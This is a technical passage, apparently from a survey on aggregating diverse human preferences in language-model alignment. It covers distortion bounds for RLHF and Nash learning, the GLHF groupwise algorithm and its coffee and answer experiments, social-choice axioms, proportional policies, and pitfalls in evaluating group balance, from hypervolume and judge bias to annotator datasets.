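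RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis lets the policy give each response any probability, which removes the practical differences between them. Their exponential loss comes from populations like this one, with β = 10. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often, in 0.025 percent of comparisons against 0.022 percent for A, because a few users value B highly. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A.

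This does no harm if the policy can give C. But suppose the reference policy gives A half the time and B the other half, and never gives C, so the trained policy can't either. RLHF then pushes the policy towards B, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. Nash learning compares the allowed responses with each other, and A beats B 73 percent of the time, so it chooses A.

The example requires comparison data that are very different from the reference policy's responses. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits the size of fitted rewards. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion grows as β · B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its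 frequency under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the same as for Nash learning. Developers who collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses therefore face much less risk of distortion than the table suggests. When the distributions differ, the paper describes the loss as unavoidable but moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

### Where the factor comes from

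The proof for Nash learning bounds the S-shaped curve σ between two straight lines. As d increases from 0 to 1, σ(βd) − ½ rises more and more slowly, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the line joining its endpoints, which has slope βℓ = σ(β) − ½.

1. Take a user who values the learned policy's response at u and a rival response at v. If u is at least v, the tangent limits how often the learned response wins. If u is below v, the other line sets a minimum on how often it loses. In both cases, its chance of winning minus ½ is at most β(u/4 − ℓv).
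2. Average over users and responses. The learned policy's win rate minus ½ is at most β(W/4 − ℓW*), where W is its average utility and W* is that of the best allowed policy.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the best one. So W/4 − ℓW* cannot be negative, and W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

D(β) is thus the steepest slope of the curve divided by its average slope. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight, and vote shares measure average utility almost perfectly. When β is large, a user votes almost the same way whether the difference in utility is 0.5 or 1.

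No method can do better than D(β) with one comparison from each user, because some populations produce votes that contain no information about which response is best. Suppose β = 4 and one of many responses is special. About 9.4 percent of users value the special response at 1 and the other responses at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. The two groups' votes cancel exactly, so each response in a comparison wins with probability one half, whichever response is special. A method can only guess which one is special and will usually be wrong, although the special response has 2.07 times the average utility of any other.

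As with hidden groups, several answers from the same user could reveal the pattern, but only if the method links them. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each user makes, the same lower bound holds for any method that gives at most an average share of the probability to a response that loses to all the others. Nash learning and RLHF both meet this condition.

### A guarantee for every group at once

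A policy can have low distortion for the whole population but high distortion for some of its members. In the example with two responses, the Nash policy gives the minority a utility of zero. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), an algorithm that extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance. The policy takes a user's group memberships as input, and the guarantee compares each group's average utility with what the best single mixture of responses would give that group.

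If nobody belonged to two groups, developers could run Nash learning separately for each. But a user may be young, a parent and an expert all at once, and can receive only one response. Training a policy for every combination of memberships would split the data among as many as 1,024 combinations for 10 groups. GLHF instead keeps one mixture of responses π_k and one weight w_k for each of K groups, and learns both from one comparison per user:

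1. Start every mixture at the reference policy and every weight at 1/K.
2. When a user arrives, average the mixtures of that user's groups, weighting group k by α_k · w_k, where α_k is a learning rate. The result is the current policy π for this user.
3. Show the user two responses. In active sampling, the first comes from π and the second is picked at random from the rest. In passive sampling, both are picked at random.
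4. Score the responses. Under active sampling, the winner a gets π(b)/(π(a) + π(b)), the loser b gets −π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)), and the others get zero. Passive sampling uses π(b) and −π(a) without the denominator.
5. *Outer update.* For each of the user's groups, find the average score r_k of the responses in its mixture, and multiply w_k by 1 + α_k · r_k.
6. *Inner update.* In the same mixtures, multiply each response's probability by exp(η_k · score), where η_k is another learning rate, and rescale. If the result breaks the KL limit, replace it with the closest mixture that respects it.
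7. Lower a group's learning rates as its scores accumulate. Whenever a rate falls, pull the corresponding weight or mixture slightly back towards its starting value.
8. After T users, return the average of the T policies. To answer a new user, pick one of the T at random and apply it to that user's groups.

If the policy produces the winning response 20 percent of the time and the losing response 60 percent, active sampling scores them +0.75 and −0.25, so beating a common response raises the score more than beating a rare one. The policy's own average score is always zero (here, 0.2 · 0.75 − 0.6 · 0.25 = 0), so step 5 leaves the sum of the weights unchanged. Step 7 can raise the sum, but only slowly. If one group's mixture kept outscoring the current policy for that group's members, its weight would grow without limit, which is impossible while the sum stays fixed. The outer update therefore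 stops any group's mixture from doing much better than the policy, and the inner update stops any other fixed mixture from doing much better than the group's own.

### What GLHF guarantees

Brodkey and colleagues measure a policy's weakness in a group by its exploitability: the highest margin, wins minus losses, that any fixed mixture within the KL limit achieves against it among the group's members. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exploitability for every group k is at most

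ε_k = 8√(RH/(T·p_k)) + 8RH/(T·p_k).

Here p_k is the group's share of users. For m responses, R is m − 1 with active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 with passive sampling. H equals τ + Λ + log(2K/δ), where τ is the KL limit and Λ is the larger of 1 and log[K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))]. The number of groups, K, matters little because it appears only inside logarithms, while the size of the smallest group matters much more.

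This part of the theory is reward-free in the stronger sense, since it holds however people choose. The step from winning to welfare does assume the individual Bradley–Terry model. Applying the proof for Nash learning within each group gives

W_k ≥ W_k*/D(β) − 2ε_k/β,

where W_k is the group's average utility and W_k* is the average utility of its best fixed mixture. As data accumulate, every group's distortion falls to D(β) or below. It can even drop below 1, because the policy may give different members of a group different responses, while the benchmark gives them all the same mixture.

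The bound requires far more data than the experiments used. With six groups, four responses, τ = 0.5 and active sampling, it requires about 194,000 users from a group to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the group's exploitability is at most 0.1. An exploitability of 0.1 means that a rival mixture wins 55 percent of comparisons.

D(β) cannot be improved when group membership gives no information about members' tastes, because any such group can contain the coin-toss population. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. Let Res_k be the average utility that members would get from their individual favorites, minus W_k*. Apart from the error due to limited data, the group loses at most (D(β) − 1) · Res_k. The proof applies the same straight lines to how far each response falls short of the user's favorite.

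If β = 4, members would get 0.90 on average from their favorites, and the best fixed mixture gives them 0.85, the guaranteed distortion is about 1.07 instead of 2.07. If all the members share a favorite and the KL limit lets the policy always give it, the guaranteed distortion approaches 1. Developers who group users by taste can therefore guarantee lower distortion than those who group them by demographic category.

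Group-robust DPO compares training losses across groups, which can mislead for the reasons given earlier. GLHF instead compares each group's welfare with the best welfare that group could get.

### Four coffees and six answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The team converted the ratings to utilities, simulated one comparison per person in which the higher-rated coffee always won, and measured welfare on people left out of training.

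In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Combining its ratings produced 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

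Picking coffees at random served the worst-off group better than either method that ignored groups. Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. GLHF's advantage over random choice was small, partly because the KL limit of 0.5 prevents any policy from giving one coffee more than about 73 percent of the time, which makes all policies more alike. Random choice did much worse when picking among answers, because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

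The theory guarantees nothing when the higher-rated option always wins (infinite β), so these results are better than it guarantees. With β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, far below the theoretical limit of 2.07. When votes on coffee were very noisy, with β at 1 or below, GLHF with passive sampling did slightly worse than random choice. Active sampling helped a little. In the study of answers, it needed only 674 comparisons to match passive sampling's final result.

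Both studies were exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. The larger limitation is that GLHF stores a probability for each of a few fixed responses to one prompt. A version for a deployed language model would need a neural network that generalizes between responses.

### Axioms that a fitted reward violates

Distortion measures how much users lose. An older approach from social choice theory lists conditions that any reasonable way of combining votes should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two such conditions to learned rewards:

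- *Pareto optimality.* If every voter ranks one response above another, so does the learned reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency.* If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the learned reward must produce it.

They assume that each voter ranks responses by a weighted sum of known features, and that the learned reward is also such a sum. They then prove that fitting a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate both conditions, even when every voter's complete ranking is available. Their example uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough.

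For example, let four responses have the features A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1), C = (0, 0) and D = (−0.002, 0.003). Three-quarters of voters add the two features, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. The rest want the first feature to be as low as possible, so they rank them D, C, B, A. The fitted Bradley–Terry reward has weights of about 0.58 and 0.26, so it puts D slightly below C, even though every voter ranks D above C. Its ranking therefore also differs from the majority's.

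The reward has only two weights, and the large disputed differences between A, B and the others determine them. The small difference on which everyone agrees has almost no influence. If the reward could take any value for each response, the fit would follow the Borda count, which preserves unanimous preferences but not always the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that moderate flexibility is not enough, since Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for one-layer neural networks of any fixed width. Under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality holds for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal lengths, though majority consistency can still fail.

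Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to objectives by treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can then receive the higher reward.

How much a violation matters depends on its size, which the axioms don't measure. In the example, giving C instead of D leaves voters 0.001 or 0.002 points worse off, while the gap between A and B is 1 point. Such an error would barely affect distortion.

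Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. The rule requires every voter's ranking to fit the linear model. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption by letting each response's reward deviate from the linear formula and keeping the total deviation small. This adjustment is unavailable for new responses, so only the linear part can score them. On a real dataset, the linear part violated the axioms 16 percent less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward.

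### Giving each opinion its share

Majority consistency is itself disputable. Like the von Neumann winner, a policy that maximizes a majority-consistent reward can ignore 49 percent of people. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, aims instead to give each response about as often as people name it as their favorite. It satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity.* Moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the policy give it less often.
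- *Pareto efficiency.* The policy favors a response that everyone prefers over the alternative.
- *Population-proportional alignment.* A response that is the favorite of a share w of people gets a probability of at least α · w, where α is above zero and depends on the population.
- *Population-bounded manipulability.* A group with share w cannot raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For a group of 20 percent, the limit is 60 percent.

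The policy can be computed without recording which group each person belongs to. As the section on data collection explained, the share of people whose favorite is response i cannot exceed that response's win rate against any other response. Its lowest win rate, uᵢ, is therefore an upper bound on that share. The policy gives response i with probability uᵢ / Σ uⱼ. If there are two responses, with win rates of 51 and 49 percent, the policy gives them with those same probabilities.

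With more than two responses, the limits can be too generous. If half of people rank A first, then C, then B, and the other half rank them in reverse, every comparison is a tie. The policy then gives each response a third of the time, even though C is nobody's favorite. A and B each get only two-thirds of their fair share, which is half the time. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of the fair share. That bound is two-thirds in this example and one-tenth for 20 responses.

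The method also assumes that each person always chooses according to a fixed ranking. Suppose everyone slightly prefers A to B and picks A 60 percent of the time. The policy then gives B 40 percent of the time, although nobody prefers it. The method treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a divided population, rather than of weak preferences as in distortion theory.

No method can both respect these shares and always choose a response that beats every other by majority. A compromise is to multiply each uᵢ by exp(κuᵢ) before rescaling. (κ is β in the paper, but β already has two other meanings here.) When κ = 0, this gives the policy above. As κ grows, the policy moves towards always giving the response with the highest uᵢ. In the 51–49 example, the leading response gets 56 percent when κ = 10 and 88 percent when κ = 100.

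Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Raising κ increased the win rate against a random choice from 60 to 78 percent, but it reduced what the worst-off film received from 49 percent of its fair share to zero. Results with Qwen2.5-3B were weaker. On questions about favorite colors, the proportional policy gave the worst-off color only 9 percent of its fair share, compared with zero for DPO, and had a win rate of 62 percent, compared with 86 percent for DPO. On general instructions, the proportional policy raised the lowest percentage of a fair share from 38 to 50 for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 13 to 14 for groups that differed in expertise.

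### Average, worst-off or proportional?

These aims can diverge widely, as they do in the population where the majority has mild preferences and the minority has intense ones. The table assumes that developers know everyone's utilities and must use one policy for all.

| Aim | Share of A | Minority's utility | Majority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
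| Smallest worst-group regret | 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Smallest worst-group distortion | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Proportional to favorites | 30% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Highest worst-group utility | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Majority winner | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Maximizing average utility leaves the majority with nothing, and following the majority does the same to the minority. Protecting the worst-off group could mean giving response A anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether developers compare the groups' utilities, their losses (regret) or the fraction each gets of its own best result. Comparing losses favors the minority because it has more to lose, while comparing utilities favors the majority because it gets little from either response.

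These aims also require different information. The proportional policy needs only each person's favorite, so it treats the two groups' preferences as equally strong. Every other aim except the majority winner needs utilities that developers can compare between people. The individual Bradley–Terry model provides these utilities by assuming that everyone has the same β, so it treats careless answers as weak preferences. If the majority cared as much as the minority but answered carelessly, the policy with the highest estimated average utility would still give the majority nothing.

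If the policy can condition on the user's group, it can give each group its favorite, as in the first section's example, and average utility rises to 0.475.

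## Testing whether a trained policy is balanced

In the last example, different aims called for anything from always giving response A to never giving it. Developers therefore have to say which aim they mean before they can test whether a policy is balanced. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, write down the objectives or groups, the rule for combining them, and the result that would count as failure.
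2. Set aside comparisons for every objective and every group. Split the data by annotator, so that nobody's choices appear in both the training and the test data.
3. Train and test several settings of the weights, minimums or targets.
4. Check the policy's probabilities on the held-out pairs.
5. Generate new responses and have people, or an evaluator that played no part in training, compare them with a baseline's.
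6. Report every objective and group separately, with margins of error, before giving any summary number.

Developers have to choose the criterion before training, because if they compute several measures afterward, they can often find one that favors the new policy.

### Stored pairs and new responses

The easiest test to run uses held-out pairs of responses. For each objective, Chen and colleagues average σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) over these pairs, where y_w is the better response on that objective and y_l is the worse one. This requires no judge and no random sampling, so repeating the test gives the same number.

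However, the score depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. If the policy gives the better response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the worse one 10⁻⁴⁵, the score is 0.99999, although the policy will almost never produce either.

The score also provides little information about how a policy handles conflict. When two objectives favor opposite responses, their scores on that pair always add up to 1. In Chen and colleagues' summary data, the labels conflicted on 60 percent of pairs. If the held-out pairs conflict at the same rate, the two objectives' average scores can add up to at most 0.6 + 2 · 0.4 = 1.4. If both averages rise, the increase in their sum comes entirely from pairs on which the objectives agree.

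Only new responses show what users will actually get.

### Pareto plots and hypervolume

A Pareto frontier plot has one axis for each objective and one point for each tested policy, and the Pareto-optimal points form the frontier. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) tests 11 settings of the weights for two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Its method, MAESTRO, trains a single policy that takes the weights in its prompt, and trains it more on the weights where it performs worst.

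The plot is informative only if the objectives conflict. In Lee and colleagues' summarization task, the two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to plot.

Hypervolume summarizes the frontier as one number. With two objectives, it is the area of all points that some policy matches or beats on both objectives, bounded below by a chosen reference point. Higher values are better, unlike for the gap measure in the rewarded soups experiments.

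Suppose a developer trains policies with three weight settings, then does the same with a different training method. The developer scores each policy on helpfulness and harmlessness, using (0, 0) as the reference point.

| Weights | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.35 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.45 |
| Hypervolume | 0.37 | 0.415 |

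The area is the sum of one strip for each increase in harmlessness, starting from the most helpful policy. The first method's area is 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.37, and the second's is 1.0 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.15 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.415.

Hypervolume rises by 12 percent although harmlessness falls at every setting. The highest minimum score across objectives also falls, from 0.5 to 0.45, and mixing the second method's policies cannot raise it because none of them scores above 0.45 on harmlessness.

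The result also depends on the reference point. If the developer treats a harmlessness of 0.3 as the lowest acceptable level and moves the reference point to (0, 0.3), the first method's hypervolume is 0.16 and the second's is 0.125, so the ranking reverses. A policy that falls below the reference point on any objective adds nothing to the hypervolume.

According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common rule is to place the reference point slightly below the worst value on each objective among the undominated results of all the compared methods. Adding another method can therefore change the scores of the existing ones. Inverted generational distance, the average distance from a reference frontier to the nearest tested policy, has a similar problem. The true frontier is unknown, so *Beyond Compromise* (2026) builds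 the reference frontier from the methods it compares.

### Measures for particular weights and targets

Lee and colleagues also report the weighted score at the weights the user requested, and the lowest weighted score across all the weights they tested. In the example above, the average weighted score rises from 0.63 to 0.69, while the lowest falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The lowest score shows a loss that does not appear in the average or the hypervolume.

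Even so, it measures performance under the worst-served weights, not on the worst objective, because a weighted sum can be as high for a policy that does poorly on one objective as for a balanced one.

A policy's distance to a target set depends on where the developer sets the target. Suppose policy X wins 48 percent of comparisons on each of two objectives, while policy Y wins 60 percent on one and 42 percent on the other. The table gives each policy's straight-line distance to a target that requires the same win rate on both objectives.

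| Required win rate | Distance for X | Distance for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The policies tie on the easy target, X is closer to the middle one, and Y is slightly closer to the ambitious one. Using the largest shortfall as the distance makes the ranking depend less on the choice of target. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PROSPER, show that for any required win rate of at least one half, this distance against the worst opponent is the required rate minus the policy's lowest win rate, so changing the target within that range doesn't change the ranking.

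### Bias in the evaluator

Scoring a policy with reward models assumes that a reward exists, even if the training method avoided that assumption. The scores also have an arbitrary zero point, which made the projection method's small shortfall against MaxMin-RLHF hard to interpret. A policy may also have learned the quirks of the reward models used in training.

To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses with reward models they had not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but scores collapsed for Rewards-in-Context, which writes target reward values into the prompt.

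A language-model judge can compare responses without assigning rewards, but its instructions may contain their own weighting of the objectives. For example, GPT-5.1 put harmlessness first even when judging RACO policies trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. Asking about one objective at a time avoids this, although the judge can still make mistakes.

If the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, they pull every win rate towards 50 percent. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that their GPT-4o judge was between 80 and 91 percent accurate, depending on the language and the value in question. If the true win rate were 70 percent, the measured win rate would be 62 percent with a judge that is 80 percent accurate and 66 percent with one that is 91 percent accurate. Two language groups that a policy serves equally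 well could then appear to be 4 points apart.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated evaluators in *PRISM-X*. They asked 530 people to talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o simulate the same people.

| | People | GPT-4o playing those people |
|---|---|---|
| First-listed model ranked best | 24% | 45% |
| Last-listed model ranked best | 29% | 7% |
| Favorite matches the person's own ranking | 69% | 32% |

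The human figure in the last row is the agreement between each person's ratings and that same person's ranking. Guessing would match 25 percent of the time. GPT-4o did better, at 40 percent, when it ranked the human conversations instead of holding its own. In both cases, its overall ranking of the four models was close to the human one. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to compare models on average, but they are weak evidence about how well a policy serves particular people.

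Human judgments are also biased. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a person would choose it by 1.57. Evaluators should see the responses in random order, and developers should report results with and without a correction for length.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose ten groups each prefer the trained policy to a baseline exactly half the time, and 100 people from each group make one comparison. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten rates is about 1.54 standard errors below the true value, or about 42 percent, and the highest is about 58 percent. A test would typically show a gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest rates, even though the policy serves all ten groups equally well. With 1,000 comparisons from each group, the expected lowest rate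 would be 47.6 percent.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerate the true differences. The exaggeration is greatest when some groups are small, which is common. In a diabetes example from *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people.

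Several remedies are available:

- *Choose the groups in advance.* *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends basing them on the decision at hand instead of the data, and reporting the worst group alongside the average.
- *Allow for the number of groups.* If all ten true rates are 50 percent, the chance that at least one observed rate is 42 percent or lower is about one half. The lowest rate would have to be 36 percent or lower to be significant at the 5 percent level.
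- *Find and measure the worst group with separate samples.* The second sample gives an unbiased win rate for whichever group the first one selected, as long as the samples are independent. The coffee study in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* similarly reserved about a tenth of its ratings for choosing groups.
- *Correct the spread.* The observed variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so developers can subtract an estimate of the latter. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues' estimator corrects for both. In their test on income data, apparently significant group differences were no longer significant after the correction.
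- *Borrow information from other groups.* *SureMap* (2024) explains that a group's own average is unbiased but unreliable when the group is small. Pulling it towards the overall average adds some bias but can greatly reduce the random error. If true win rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best adjustment in the ten-group example moves an observed 42 percent to 46 percent.

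Using one sample to find the worst-off group and another to measure its win rate can understate the problem. Suppose one group's true win rate is 40 percent and the other nine are at 50 percent. With 50 comparisons from each group in the first sample, developers pick the right group only about half the time, so the win rate measured in the second sample averages about 45 percent instead of 40. Borrowing information from other groups can also hide a small group that is badly served, so developers should publish the unadjusted rate as well.

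All these calculations treat comparisons as independent, but answers from the same person usually resemble each other. If each person makes 19 comparisons and the correlation between that person's answers is 0.1, 100 comparisons carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

### Datasets that record who the annotators are

Testing by group requires data that link each choice to the person who made it, and such data are uncommon. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that major model developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has 169,352 comparisons but does not identify who made them.

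The main early exception is PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced. Its 1,500 participants described their backgrounds and values, then rated responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden from them. Two later datasets build on PRISM. PRISM-X brought back 530 of those participants two years later, and Community Alignment, collected by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, is much larger.

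| | PRISM | PRISM-X | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 530 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 52 | 5 |
| Judgments | 68,371 ratings | 67,821 judgments | 233,319 comparisons |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 16 by design | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Unlike a simple choice, PRISM's ratings show how strongly people prefer a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the highest and lowest ratings within a conversation were typically 52 points apart. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that people in Community Alignment picked only the best of four responses, so the data do not rank the other three.

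PRISM is best suited to comparing Britain and the United States, because it has a census-matched sample of 300 people from each. Its samples from the other 33 countries average only about 27 people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two countries may reflect what people asked about rather than what they prefer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) assigns 85 percent of each country's users to training and the rest to testing. This prevents leakage between the two sets, but a country with 27 users has only about four in the test set.

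PRISM-X has the advantage that people judged new responses from policies trained on their own earlier ratings. Compared with the original model, a DPO model trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and a version personalized to each user scored 5.8 points higher, so most of the gain came from the pooled data. PRISM-X had only about ten people per country, which is too few to compare countries.

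Community Alignment is the best of the three for comparing groups, because many people judged the same responses. It also has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. Ten people are still too few to compare groups on a single prompt. With five people from each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their choice rates can be 32 percentage points, so developers need to average over many prompts.

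The responses also have to differ in ways that matter to the groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four responses sampled from the same model included one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. If no response expresses those values, people who want them can't show that preference, and a test may wrongly find that the groups agree. Asking the model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60 percent. In training experiments on PRISM prompts, this change raised fine-tuned models' win rates on a chosen value from near chance to roughly 70–90 percent.

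### Common symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume rises but the lowest score falls | One objective improved at another's expense | Report each objective and try other reference points |
| Scores on stored pairs improve but new responses do not | The policy produces responses unlike the stored ones | Have people compare new responses |
| A policy does well only on the reward models used in training | It learned those models' quirks | Rescore the same responses with unused reward models |
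| One group always has the highest loss | Its members disagree with each other | Subtract the lowest loss achievable for that group |
| A different group is worst in each test | Sampling error | Measure the selected group again with new data |
| All groups seem to want the same thing | The stored responses are too similar | Collect choices between deliberately varied responses |
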